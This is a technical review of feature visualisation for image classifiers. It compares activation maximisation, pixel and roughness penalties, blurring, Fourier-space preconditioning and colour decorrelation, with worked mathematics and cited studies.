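# Feature visualisation methods compared: penalties, transformations, real examples, layers, transformers and video

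## What feature visualisation does, and why plain optimisation fails

Feature visualisation is a way of studying an artificial neural network by making an input, usually an image, that strongly activates one chosen part of it. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels little by little until that part responds strongly. The finished image should show what the part responds to, such as stripes, fur or a dog's head. The usual form of the technique is called activation maximisation. Feature visualisation belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks work inside.

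Feature visualisation can be written in one line of mathematics. Without additions, the method fails on ordinary image classifiers because it produces images that activate the chosen part very strongly but look like static to people. Most research since has therefore focused on additions to the method, each of which has a drawback.

### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights by repeatedly shifting them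 slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on labelled images.

Much of this work began on convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same weights, called a filter, at every position. For example, one channel in an early layer might respond to vertical edges, with each of its neurons covering one place in the image. The last layer gives each class, such as "goose" or "bell pepper", a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A "unit" is whatever one wants to visualise, such as a neuron, a channel or a class score.

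### The objective and a single run

Write x for the image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. Activation maximisation looks for

x* = argmax a(x),

the image at which the activation is highest. For a deep network there is no formula for x*, since a(x) can have many separate peaks, so the search climbs from wherever it starts. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out in training how to change the weights, can equally well work out how to change the input. It gives the gradient ∂a/∂x, a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. The image then takes a small step in that direction,

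x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size. The weights stay exactly as training left them.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, shows the result of optimising an image for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The program starts with an image of random values. At each step, it runs the image forward through the network to get the activation, runs backward to get the gradient, and adds η times the gradient to the image. The new image looks almost the same but activates the unit a little more. The program stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, which is 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025). CaffeNet classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but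 a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning values that change sharply from one pixel to the next.

For a unit that only takes a weighted sum of the image's pixels, a(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every point. Each step of gradient ascent therefore adds a multiple of w, and the image comes to look like the unit's own weights. Doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so the values grow in magnitude without limit unless the size of x is bounded from the start.

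### From cat neurons to ImageNet

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Researchers can search a collection of photographs for an artificial neuron's preferred stimuli in the same way, but a photograph contains many things. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. Researchers hoped to avoid this ambiguity by generating the image from scratch.

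Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used two kinds of network that learn without labels, on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They started each run from uniform random pixels and, after every step, rescaled the image to the average magnitude (norm) of the images in the dataset. They tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Units in the third layer produced digit-like shapes or corners. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the runs no longer converged on a single pattern, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to the greater complexity of the images. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect simple pictures of higher-layer units at larger sizes, but they had hopes for convolutional networks.

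Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They maximised a class's logit minus a penalty on the overall size of the pixel values, and obtained images with recognisable pieces of the class. They chose the logit because a search can also raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, which shows little about the class itself. The first readable ImageNet pictures were therefore already made with a regulariser, an added term or procedure that steers the search towards images people can read.

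The core method has hardly changed since. Zhu and Cangelosi start from the same objective and update rule. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies gradient ascent, with several regularisers, to features inside diffusion models, a type of network that generates images.

### Why the result is noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that plain optimisation produces noise even when the step size is carefully tuned. Yet the search can score very well on the objective it is optimising. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and optimised it until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

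These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Gradient steps can produce the first kind of image by starting from noise and the second by starting from a photograph. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with the weighted sum from above. Suppose w has n entries of average magnitude m, and every pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The activation rises by εmn, which grows with the number of values even though no single value moves by more than ε. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical change would be only εm√n. With 150,528 values, the aligned pattern is about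 390 times as effective as a random one of the same size.

The aligned pattern need not look like anything recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the ideal perturbation for a simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and a person would not readily connect it with either digit. Deep networks are not linear, but they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same method to work. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a change equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label. Activation maximisation adds together hundreds of such changes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) confirms by experiment that adversarial examples get easier to construct as the input gets larger, but leaves open whether the root cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

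The best evidence for the link comes from networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Adversarial training requires low error on the worst small alteration of each training image as well as on the image itself. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with and without this requirement, then ran plain gradient ascent on units near the output. On the ordinary network they mostly got images that meant nothing to people and often still resembled the starting point. On the robust network the same procedure gave easily recognisable features without any regulariser. For a given unit, different starting images led to the same concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. This offers little help in understanding an ordinary network, because the robust one has learned different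 features.

Part of the noise comes from how the network shrinks the image. Many convolutional layers do this by moving their filter two pixels at a time, a "stride" of two. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two positions of the filter and pixels 2, 4 and 6 under one. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position that covers it, so every second pixel tends to receive more. In two dimensions the ratio reaches four to one, and the gradient contains a checkerboard pattern unrelated to what the unit detects, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Max pooling, another way of shrinking a layer, keeps only the largest value in each small window. Backpropagation then passes the whole gradient to that value's position and zero to its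 neighbours, which produces a less regular speckle.

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues followed the gradient back through a ResNet50 and saw its high-frequency content jump at each max-pooling operation. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the effect does not depend on what the network has learned. Average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, reduced the effect. They also filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as before. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that traces of the high-frequency patterns survived both blurring and random shifts of the image.

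These operations probably don't account for most of the failure. Engstrom and colleagues got readable images from an architecture that also has strides and max pooling. In their 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also searched without a gradient, using an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images at random and keeps the best. For a digit classifier, it produced static that was classified with 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet it did much worse when it mutated single pixels, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but it still passed 99% for 45 classes. Meaningless images with high activations can therefore be found with or without the gradient, though using the gradient is quick and adds a checkerboard pattern.

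There are so many of them because photographs fill almost none of the space of possible images. A rough figure follows from *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024), which describes a model that assigns a probability to every image. On ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, it needs on average 2.99 bits for each of the 12,288 values, where pure noise needs 8. The difference is about 61,600 bits per picture, so images typical of ImageNet make up at most something like one in 10^18,500 of all images of that size. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the distances between neighbouring images to estimate that 26 to 43 variables describe the variation in ImageNet, against 150,528 pixel values. Their estimate assumes that images lie on or near a smooth low-dimensional surface, which they acknowledge is controversial,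 but no plausible correction would make photographs common.

A classifier nonetheless assigns a class to every point in this space. Training determines its outputs on photographs but barely constrains them elsewhere, so the region it labels "bell pepper" can be vastly larger than the part occupied by pictures of peppers. The 2014 paper by Nguyen and colleagues gives this as its leading explanation. A search that starts from noise starts outside the region of photographs, and nothing in the objective a(x) moves it towards them.

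### Readable or faithful

The remedy is to put something into the objective that does. In its general form the problem becomes

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural and λ sets how much that counts. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives this a reading in terms of probability. If a(x) is the logarithm of the probability of the class given the image, then −λR(x) plays the part of the logarithm of how likely the image was to begin with, and the best image is one that is both plausible and typical of the class. Plain activation maximisation is the case λ = 0, in which static is as likely as a photograph.

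The researcher chooses R, so whatever R adds to the picture did not come from the network. This creates a tension between readability and faithfulness throughout the subject. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum. At one end, using no regulariser produces adversarial patterns, which are faithful in the narrow sense that the unit does respond to them, but which reveal little about how it treats photographs. At the other end, researchers pick real photographs, which are easy to read but bring back the problem of telling whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Even mild regularisers between these ends affect the picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that suppressing high frequencies also suppresses genuine detail such as edges. A unit may respond to exactly that detail. A strong prior learned from photographs gives the most lifelike pictures, but then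 nobody can be sure whether the fur in a picture came from the unit or from the prior.

*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", made before anyone looks at the image. The problem has persisted through several generations of methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that regularisers designed by hand may bring in outside biases. It also objects that newer methods, which search for a text prompt to give to an image generator, lose information through the prompt. Anyone can see at a glance whether an image is readable, but its faithfulness needs a separate test, so a more attractive image is weak evidence that a method is better.

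Methods differ in which part of the process they change. Penalties discourage extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Optimising Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves, instead of pixels makes some patterns easier to reach than others. Random shifts, rotations and scalings during optimisation favour patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. Real images can serve as examples themselves, as starting points or as targets. An image generator restricts the search to images it can produce. The result also depends on what is visualised, from a single neuron to a whole layer, as in the DeepDream pictures. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so a method tuned on convolutional networks may need changes. Text transformers take words as input, and a gradient step cannot change a word slightly. Video networks add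 time, so researchers must also decide how much one frame may differ from the next.

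## Penalties on pixel size and on roughness

The earliest additions to activation maximisation were penalties, the term R(x) in the objective a(x) − λR(x). The exponential function keeps numbers in order, so the image x* that maximises this objective also maximises

exp(a(x) − λR(x)) = exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

Dividing this product by its total over all images turns it into a probability density, and x* is the most probable image under that density. The factor exp(−λR(x)) does not depend on the network. It is a prior, an assumption about which images are likely, and every penalty implies one, whether or not the researcher intended it. For a hidden neuron, however, exp(a(x)) is only a weight that favours high activations, not a class probability. Some penalties also stay the same when every pixel brightens or darkens equally, and then the total is finite only if something else bounds the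 pixel values.

### Limits on pixel size

Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm ‖x‖², the sum of the squares of all pixel values, for their ImageNet pictures. They had trained their network on images centred on zero, so they started the search from an all-zero image and added the average training image to the result. Zero therefore stands for the average photograph, and the penalty pulls every pixel towards it. Since the gradient of λ‖x‖² is 2λx, each step becomes

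x ← (1 − 2ηλ)x + η ∂a/∂x,

which shrinks the image slightly and then adds the gradient. This shrinking goes by the name of L2 decay.

The effect of the penalty on pixel size, λ‖x‖², is easiest to see for a unit that takes a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x. The gradient of w·x − λ‖x‖² is w − 2λx, which is zero at x* = w/(2λ), so the pixel values settle at a scaled copy of the weights instead of growing without limit. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same outcome for a convolutional filter, where the optimised image roughly equals the filter. Doubling λ halves the contrast but doesn't change the pattern, so the viewer sees no difference if the software rescales the pixel values for display.

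So if w looks like static, x* does too. The general reason is Parseval's theorem. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and by this theorem the sum of the squared pixel values equals the sum of the squared wave amplitudes, with suitable scaling. A fine ripple therefore gets exactly the same L2 penalty as a broad one of the same strength. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that L2 decay amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Under this prior every pixel value is independent of its neighbours, so the prior doesn't favour smooth images either, and an image drawn from it at random is static.

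A similar result holds for deep networks, although they are not linear. At any peak of the penalised objective the total gradient is zero, so ∂a/∂x = 2λx, and the finished image is a scaled copy of the network's gradient at that image. Any checkerboards and speckle in the gradient therefore appear in the image. L2 decay still helps somewhat. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that it tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but that the optimisation failed when they made the decay too strong.

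Other size penalties penalise ordinary values less than L2 does and extreme values more. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used the α-norm, which adds up |xᵢ|^α over all pixel values, with α = 6. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, compared with four under L2. For the linear unit, the optimum is |xᵢ| = (|wᵢ|/6λ)^(1/5), with the sign of wᵢ, so a weight 32 times larger only doubles the pixel value. Unlike L2, this penalty changes the picture by evening out its contrast. It doesn't change the signs, so a checkerboard of positive and negative weights still produces a checkerboard.

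In a longer paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi treated the three colour values of a pixel as one vector and added a hard cap at twice its typical length. The cap matters most in networks without normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. In those networks, stretching the range of the image raises the activations by the same factor. With the cap but without the α-norm, pixels still tended to saturate. The linear unit is a simple example, because under a cap alone its activation is highest when every pixel with a non-zero weight is at the cap, however small the weight.

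Neither decay nor a cap empties the background. A pixel far from the main object still has a small gradient, so the search draws something there too. Yosinski and colleagues dealt with this by clipping, in two versions. One measures the length of each pixel's colour vector and sets the pixels below a chosen percentile to zero. The other clips the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring a contribution exactly means blanking the pixel and running the network again, which for their 227 × 227 images would take 51,529 runs per step. They estimated it instead by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, adding up the three products and taking the absolute value. Clipping fits no penalty of the form λR(x). Yosinski and colleagues therefore wrote the update more generally as

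x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where r is any operation that makes the image slightly more regular. For operations like this the reading as a prior is only an analogy.

### Differences between neighbouring pixels

To remove static, a penalty has to compare pixels with each other. The simplest choices add up the differences between neighbours, either as absolute values, which gives the total variation, or as squares. Three rows of four pixels show how they differ:

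| Row of pixels | Description | Sum of squared values (L2) | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | gradual ramp | 1.56 | 1 | ⅓ |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | sharp edge | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | alternating noise | 2 | 3 | 3 |

L2 penalises the edge and the noise equally, while total variation and squared differences both penalise the noise three times as much as the edge. Total variation depends only on how far the values rise, so the edge and the ramp both get a penalty of 1. Squared differences penalise the edge three times as much as the ramp, because a rise of 1 spread evenly over n steps gets a penalty of 1/n. Smearing out an edge therefore always lowers the squared-difference penalty but leaves total variation unchanged.

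Penalising squared differences corresponds to a prior in which the differences between neighbouring pixels follow a normal distribution, and penalising total variation to one in which the sizes of those differences follow an exponential distribution. A difference of more than five standard deviations occurs in about one in 1.7 million pairs of pixels under the normal distribution and about one in 1,200 under the two-sided exponential. Photographs have many edges, and as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, the differences between neighbouring pixels in them are roughly exponentially distributed.

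In two dimensions Mahendran and Vedaldi used the penalty

R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2),

which is total variation for β = 1 and the sum of squared differences for β = 2. They tried it on inversion, a related task in which the search looks for an image that reproduces all the activations a given photograph causes in a layer. With β = 1 they got isolated bright spikes. In two dimensions the total variation of a flat spot is roughly its height times its perimeter, so concentrating a sharp change in a tiny spot is cheap. The spikes appeared at the positions that the network samples when it shrinks the image. Raising β to 1.5 or 2 removed them but blurred the picture, and with β = 2 the edges looked washed out. In the 2015 paper they nevertheless chose β = 2 as the standard setting. Much of what later work cites as their total variation penalty is therefore,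 as a footnote in that paper concedes, really the squared version.

Apart from effects at the borders, a penalty on squared differences weights a wave with f cycles per pixel by 4 sin²(πf). The finest ripple, which alternates every pixel, has f = ½ and a factor of 4. A wave 16 pixels long has a factor of about 0.15, so at equal strength its penalty is 26 times smaller. A uniform change in brightness adds no penalty, which is why a roughness penalty needs a size penalty beside it. Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled both terms to be about 1 for a reasonable image, so that they could keep nearly all the settings fixed and adjust a single weight.

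Penalising high frequencies may also correct an imbalance in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues found that, among edge filters in the first layer, the five with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. Photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies. The weights on the high-frequency filters may therefore have to be larger for both kinds of filter to influence the next layer. Backpropagation would then multiply the gradient by these larger weights, amplifying its high frequencies. They call this explanation tentative. The effect would add to those of strides and pooling.

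### Blurring and bilateral filters

Many programs blur the image every few steps instead of computing a penalty. The two are closely related. A gradient step on λ times the sum of squared differences changes a pixel to

xᵢ ← (1 − 4ηλ)xᵢ + 2ηλ(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁),

which mixes it with its neighbours. With ηλ = ⅛, the new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour, and a long row of alternating zeros and ones becomes a uniform ½. The usual choice is Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve. Blurring with a width (standard deviation) of one pixel leaves about 1% of the finest ripple and 93% of a wave 16 pixels long. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as an L2 penalty on each frequency separately, with higher frequencies penalised more. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional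 Neural Networks*, likewise treat blurring the image after each step as equivalent to penalising squared differences.

A hundred blurs one pixel wide have the same effect as one blur ten pixels wide, so features added early in the search become very soft while the latest ones stay fairly sharp. This may be why Baust and colleagues found both coarse and fine structure when they filtered the image itself, but only fine detail when they filtered just the gradient. In their pictures for the class "king crab", filtering the image also brought out people in the background holding the crab, as in many of the ImageNet photographs, so the choice of filter determined whether this bias in the training data was visible.

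Total variation is harder to optimise because its gradient is undefined wherever neighbouring pixels are equal, and it encourages such flat areas. Programs either add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero or use a special solver.

A bilateral filter blurs an image but spares strong edges, because it averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives little weight to those with very different values. Tyka (2016) used it in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* to draw GoogLeNet classes such as tarantula, pelican and artichoke, and credited Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald with being among the first to use blurs and similar filters in this way. If the threshold for "very different" is well below 1, the row 0, 0, 1, 1 passes through almost unchanged, but so does 0, 1, 0, 1, since the filter averages each pixel mainly with the equal ones two places away. A bilateral filter can therefore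 remove noise only when the noise is fainter than the edges. *Feature Visualization* rates the improvement over plain blurring as slight.

Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, had mixed results with both kinds of edge-preserving method. They trained networks to recognise artificial lesions in brain scans and compared total variation smoothing with a switching bilateral filter, which replaces only pixels that differ from the median of their neighbours. Total variation smoothed the pictures subtly, but the bilateral filter smoothed them too drastically. Eitel and colleagues think this may be due to the low pixel values in the background of the scans.

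### Combining the penalties

Yosinski and colleagues found that each of their four operations (decay, blurring and the two kinds of clipping) helped on its own and that combinations helped more. They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four that complemented each other:

| Decay per step | Blur width | Blur every | Clipped by size | Clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
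| 0 | 0.5 pixels | 4 steps | 50% of pixels | none |
| 0.3 | no blur | – | 20% of pixels | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 pixels | 4 steps | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 pixels | 4 steps | none | 90% of pixels |

Yosinski and colleagues judged the combination with a decay of 0.0001 to be the best single choice and used it for most of their pictures. It has the widest blur, no clipping and hardly any decay, which suggests that blurring contributed most to the result. The combination without blurring gave high-frequency patterns. A decay of 0.3 would be expected to do this, because less than 3% of any step's contribution is left ten steps later, so the picture is little more than the sum of the last few gradients. Clipping half the pixels by size gave a sparse picture of the important regions. Yosinski and colleagues recommend looking at all four versions side by side, and report that one can nearly always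 guess the class from such a set. However, they selected the pictures they printed and did not test this with other viewers.

### Comparing the priors

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) compared the main penalties in a supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, mostly on class outputs of CaffeNet. To avoid favouring their own method, they used classes already pictured in earlier papers. Gaussian blur made the pictures easier to recognise but removed sharp edges. The α-norm suppressed extreme values without making the colours realistic. Total variation alone gave better pictures than the methods that came before Mahendran and Vedaldi, and adding jitter, a random shift of the image before each step, did not visibly improve them. They used true total variation, running 100 steps of a separate solver after every step on the activation to find a smoother image close to the current one.

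Gaussian blur did as well as total variation when they combined it with jitter and reduced its width during the run. They attribute this to heavy blurring early on, which leads the search to images with more overall structure, and weak blurring at the end, which lets the edges return. If so, the timing of the smoothing matters more than the choice between blur and total variation.

They used the same idea to reduce repetition. Very strong smoothing tends to give one blurry object in the middle of the picture, so they began with strong total variation smoothing, relaxed it over three phases of 150 steps each, and then sharpened mainly the centre. The pictures had far fewer repeated fragments, though some still showed more than one object.

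Nguyen and colleagues based the comparison on their own judgement, call it subjective, and did not publish all of the experiments behind it. Measured comparisons exist mainly for inversion. Baust and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, from a layer of one network and checked whether a different network still recognised them. For images reconstructed from VGG19, total variation preserved the class in 44.0% of cases, and a method that smooths both the gradient and the image did so in 13.8%. For DenseNet121, a much deeper network, the figures were 5.9% for total variation and 10.4% for the other method, which suggests that the best smoothing method depends on the network.

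The right penalty strength also depends on the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of inversions from four layers of AlexNet, made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred at least a weak penalty at every layer, and a strong one for the deepest. Strong penalties made reconstructions from early layers much less accurate but hardly affected those from deep layers. These results may not carry over exactly to activation maximisation, which is a harder problem than inversion because one unit constrains the image much less than a whole layer's activations do.

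### What smoothing removes

Smoothing also weakens real detail, sometimes severely. Suppose a linear unit detects both the finest possible stripes and waves 16 pixels long, with weights 26 times as strong for the stripes. With a penalty on squared differences, the amplitude of each wave in the optimal image is proportional to the unit's weight for it divided by 4 sin²(πf), where f is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. The stripes and the waves are then about equally strong in the image. A viewer would conclude that the unit responds equally to both, when it responds far more strongly to the stripes. If a unit detects only fine stripes, the penalty would make the picture fainter, and a program that keeps only the patterns that survive repeated blurring could show nothing recognisable.

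The harm is probably greatest in early layers, where units respond to fine edges and textures. This fits the poor reconstructions that Mahendran and Vedaldi got from those layers with strong penalties. Smoothing does not always hide differences in edge sharpness, however. Eitel and colleagues trained one network on square lesions with sharp edges and another on round lesions with soft edges, and the pictures from the first network had sharper edges.

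Penalties on neighbouring pixels also do little to improve the composition of a picture. Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their 2019 survey that handmade priors match only the local statistics of photographs. A picture for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of shiny green skin instead of one pepper. Since each piece can be smooth inside and have clean edges, a roughness penalty does not particularly favour the single pepper. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) calls total variation a weak but relatively unbiased prior, and reports much clearer inversions when an untrained convolutional network generates the image.

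A weak prior makes it easier to tell where a feature came from. Yosinski and colleagues point to pictures of beetles with coherent structure across more than 100 pixels. None of their operations contains any information about beetles, so that structure must come from the classifier. They take this as evidence that a classifier learns more about the overall shape of objects than the earlier unrecognisable images suggested.

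## Optimising in Fourier space

A roughness penalty lowers the score of every image with fine detail, so the image that scores best is not the one that activates the unit most. Researchers can instead keep the objective unchanged and make the search take larger steps towards broad patterns than towards fine ones. They usually do this by describing the image as a sum of waves and adjusting the waves instead of the pixels.

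### Images as sums of waves

Take a grey image of N × N pixels. A wave across it is a pattern of parallel light and dark bands, with u cycles from left to right and v cycles from top to bottom. The ratio of u to v sets the angle of the bands, and f = √(u² + v²) is the wave's frequency. Any image is exactly a sum of such waves:

x(m, n) = (1/N²) Σ r(u, v) cos(2π(um + vn)/N + φ(u, v)),

where m and n are the pixel's column and row. The magnitude r is the strength of a wave, and the phase φ fixes where its bands lie. Changing the phase by half a cycle turns the light bands dark and the dark bands light. The term with u = v = 0 gives the average brightness.

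The two-dimensional Fourier transform, written F, computes the magnitudes and phases from the pixels, and its inverse F⁻¹ rebuilds the pixels without loss. Programs store each magnitude r and its phase φ as one complex number, z = re^(iφ), called a Fourier coefficient.

In photographs the magnitudes fall roughly in proportion to 1/f, so photographs resemble each other much more in their magnitudes than in their phases. An edge is sharp only if waves of many frequencies change from dark to light at the same place, which depends on their phases. In 1981 Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. People recognise the result as the photograph that supplied the phases, as *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) recounts.

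### Moving the maximum or changing the path

A maximum of a(x) is a point where the gradient ∂a/∂x is zero. A penalty λR(x) moves it to a point where ∂a/∂x = λ ∂R/∂x. Filtering the gradient instead gives the update

x ← x + ηK ∂a/∂x,

where K is a smoothing operation such as a Gaussian blur. As long as K weakens patterns without removing any of them completely, this step is zero only where the gradient itself is zero. The maxima stay where they were.

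Changing coordinates has the same effect as filtering the gradient. Suppose x = Az, where z holds the new coordinates and A is an invertible linear operation. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ ∂a/∂x, so a step in z changes the image by ηAAᵀ ∂a/∂x. This is a filtered gradient with K = AAᵀ. In optimisation, both methods are called preconditioning.

The search's path matters because a(x) has many peaks, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the search climbs to that peak. *Feature Visualization* explains that a preconditioner enlarges some basins and shrinks others, so the same random start can lead to a different picture.

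Blurring the gradient suppresses fine detail much less than blurring the image does. Suppose each step adds the finest ripple at strength 1, and each blur leaves 0.7% of it. Blurring only the gradient lets the ripple build up to strength 7 over 1,000 steps. Blurring the whole image after each step also removes nearly all of the ripple left from earlier steps, so its strength never reaches 0.01. Filtering the gradient therefore slows the growth of fine detail, but the detail still accumulates if the gradient keeps adding it. Audun Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and a year later Alexander Mordvintsev evened out the strength of the gradient's frequencies.

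### Weights that fall with frequency

Olah and colleagues built the change of coordinates into the image itself. Their program optimises a set of coefficients z and computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where ⊙ means that each coefficient has its own weight, and the weights w fall with frequency. They recommend coordinates in which the values for typical images are uncorrelated and have equal energy. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but if the correlation is the same everywhere in the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. One weight per frequency is then enough to equalise the energy. Since the magnitudes of photographs fall roughly as 1/f, the natural choice is w = 1/f, which is also the default in Lucent, a software library that borrows from their code.

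The weight w scales a gradient step twice. Let g be the gradient with respect to the image's coefficient at some frequency. That coefficient is wz, so the gradient with respect to z is wg, and a plain step changes z by ηwg. This changes the image's coefficient by ηw²g. If w = 1/f and g is equally strong at both frequencies, a wave with 32 cycles across the image changes 1/1024 as much as a wave with one cycle.

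Olah and colleagues, however, used Adam instead of plain steps. Adam is an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so that all coordinates move at about the same speed. This cancels both the weight in the gradient and the size of g, so the image's coefficient moves by about ηw. The wave with 32 cycles now moves roughly 1/32 as far as the wave with one, and the excess of high frequencies that strides and pooling add to the gradient no longer produces larger steps. If every coefficient moves steadily in one direction, the finished image has magnitudes proportional to 1/f, much like a photograph.

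Adam does the opposite when the coordinates are pixels. It moves every pixel value up or down by about the same amount, which is also how Goodfellow and colleagues constructed their adversarial examples. *Feature Visualization* compares the steepest directions under several measures of distance. When distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest direction contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, while in the decorrelated coordinates it contains fewer.

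Optimising in Fourier coordinates without weights makes very little difference. By Parseval's theorem, a plain gradient step on unweighted coefficients changes the image in the same direction as a step on the pixels and differs only in length. Zhu and Cangelosi give pseudocode for this unweighted version, with a random shift, scaling or rotation at each step, and say that the Fourier form suppresses high-frequency noise. If their program follows the pseudocode, the improvement must come from the random transformations.

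Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their weights only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser. The picture kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of ordinary gradient steps, so the search in pixels may just be slow. But the weights still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was switched off.

A linear unit with an L2 penalty shows how both can be true. Its objective has a single peak, which no change of coordinates can move. Suppose the weights are 1/f and plain gradient ascent moves the one-cycle wave 10% of its remaining distance to the peak at each step. That wave is within 1% of the peak after 44 steps, while the 32-cycle wave takes about 47,000. After 2,560 steps, the number Olah and colleagues used, the 32-cycle wave has covered only 22% of the distance, so the picture is smoother than the one at the peak. In this example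 the regularisation comes entirely from stopping early. With Adam the difference in speed is smaller, and in a deep network the search may also end on another peak.

Olah and colleagues thought the pictures looked much better and developed faster with the weights, but they warned that a fair comparison is difficult because each set of coordinates needs its own settings.

### Decorrelating colours

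The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colours. In photographs, a pixel with a high red value usually has high green and blue values too. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix Σ of the colours in the training set and factored it as LLᵀ with a Cholesky decomposition. The program optimises three uncorrelated values y for each pixel and computes the colours as Ly. A plain gradient step then moves the colours by ηΣg, where g is now the gradient with respect to the colours.

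Suppose red and green each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A gradient towards more red alone now raises red by 1 and green by 0.9. The search moves both colours together 19 times as fast as it moves them apart, so it adjusts brightness much faster than hue. This should make garish colours less common, although a unit that responds to a strong colour can still produce it given enough steps.

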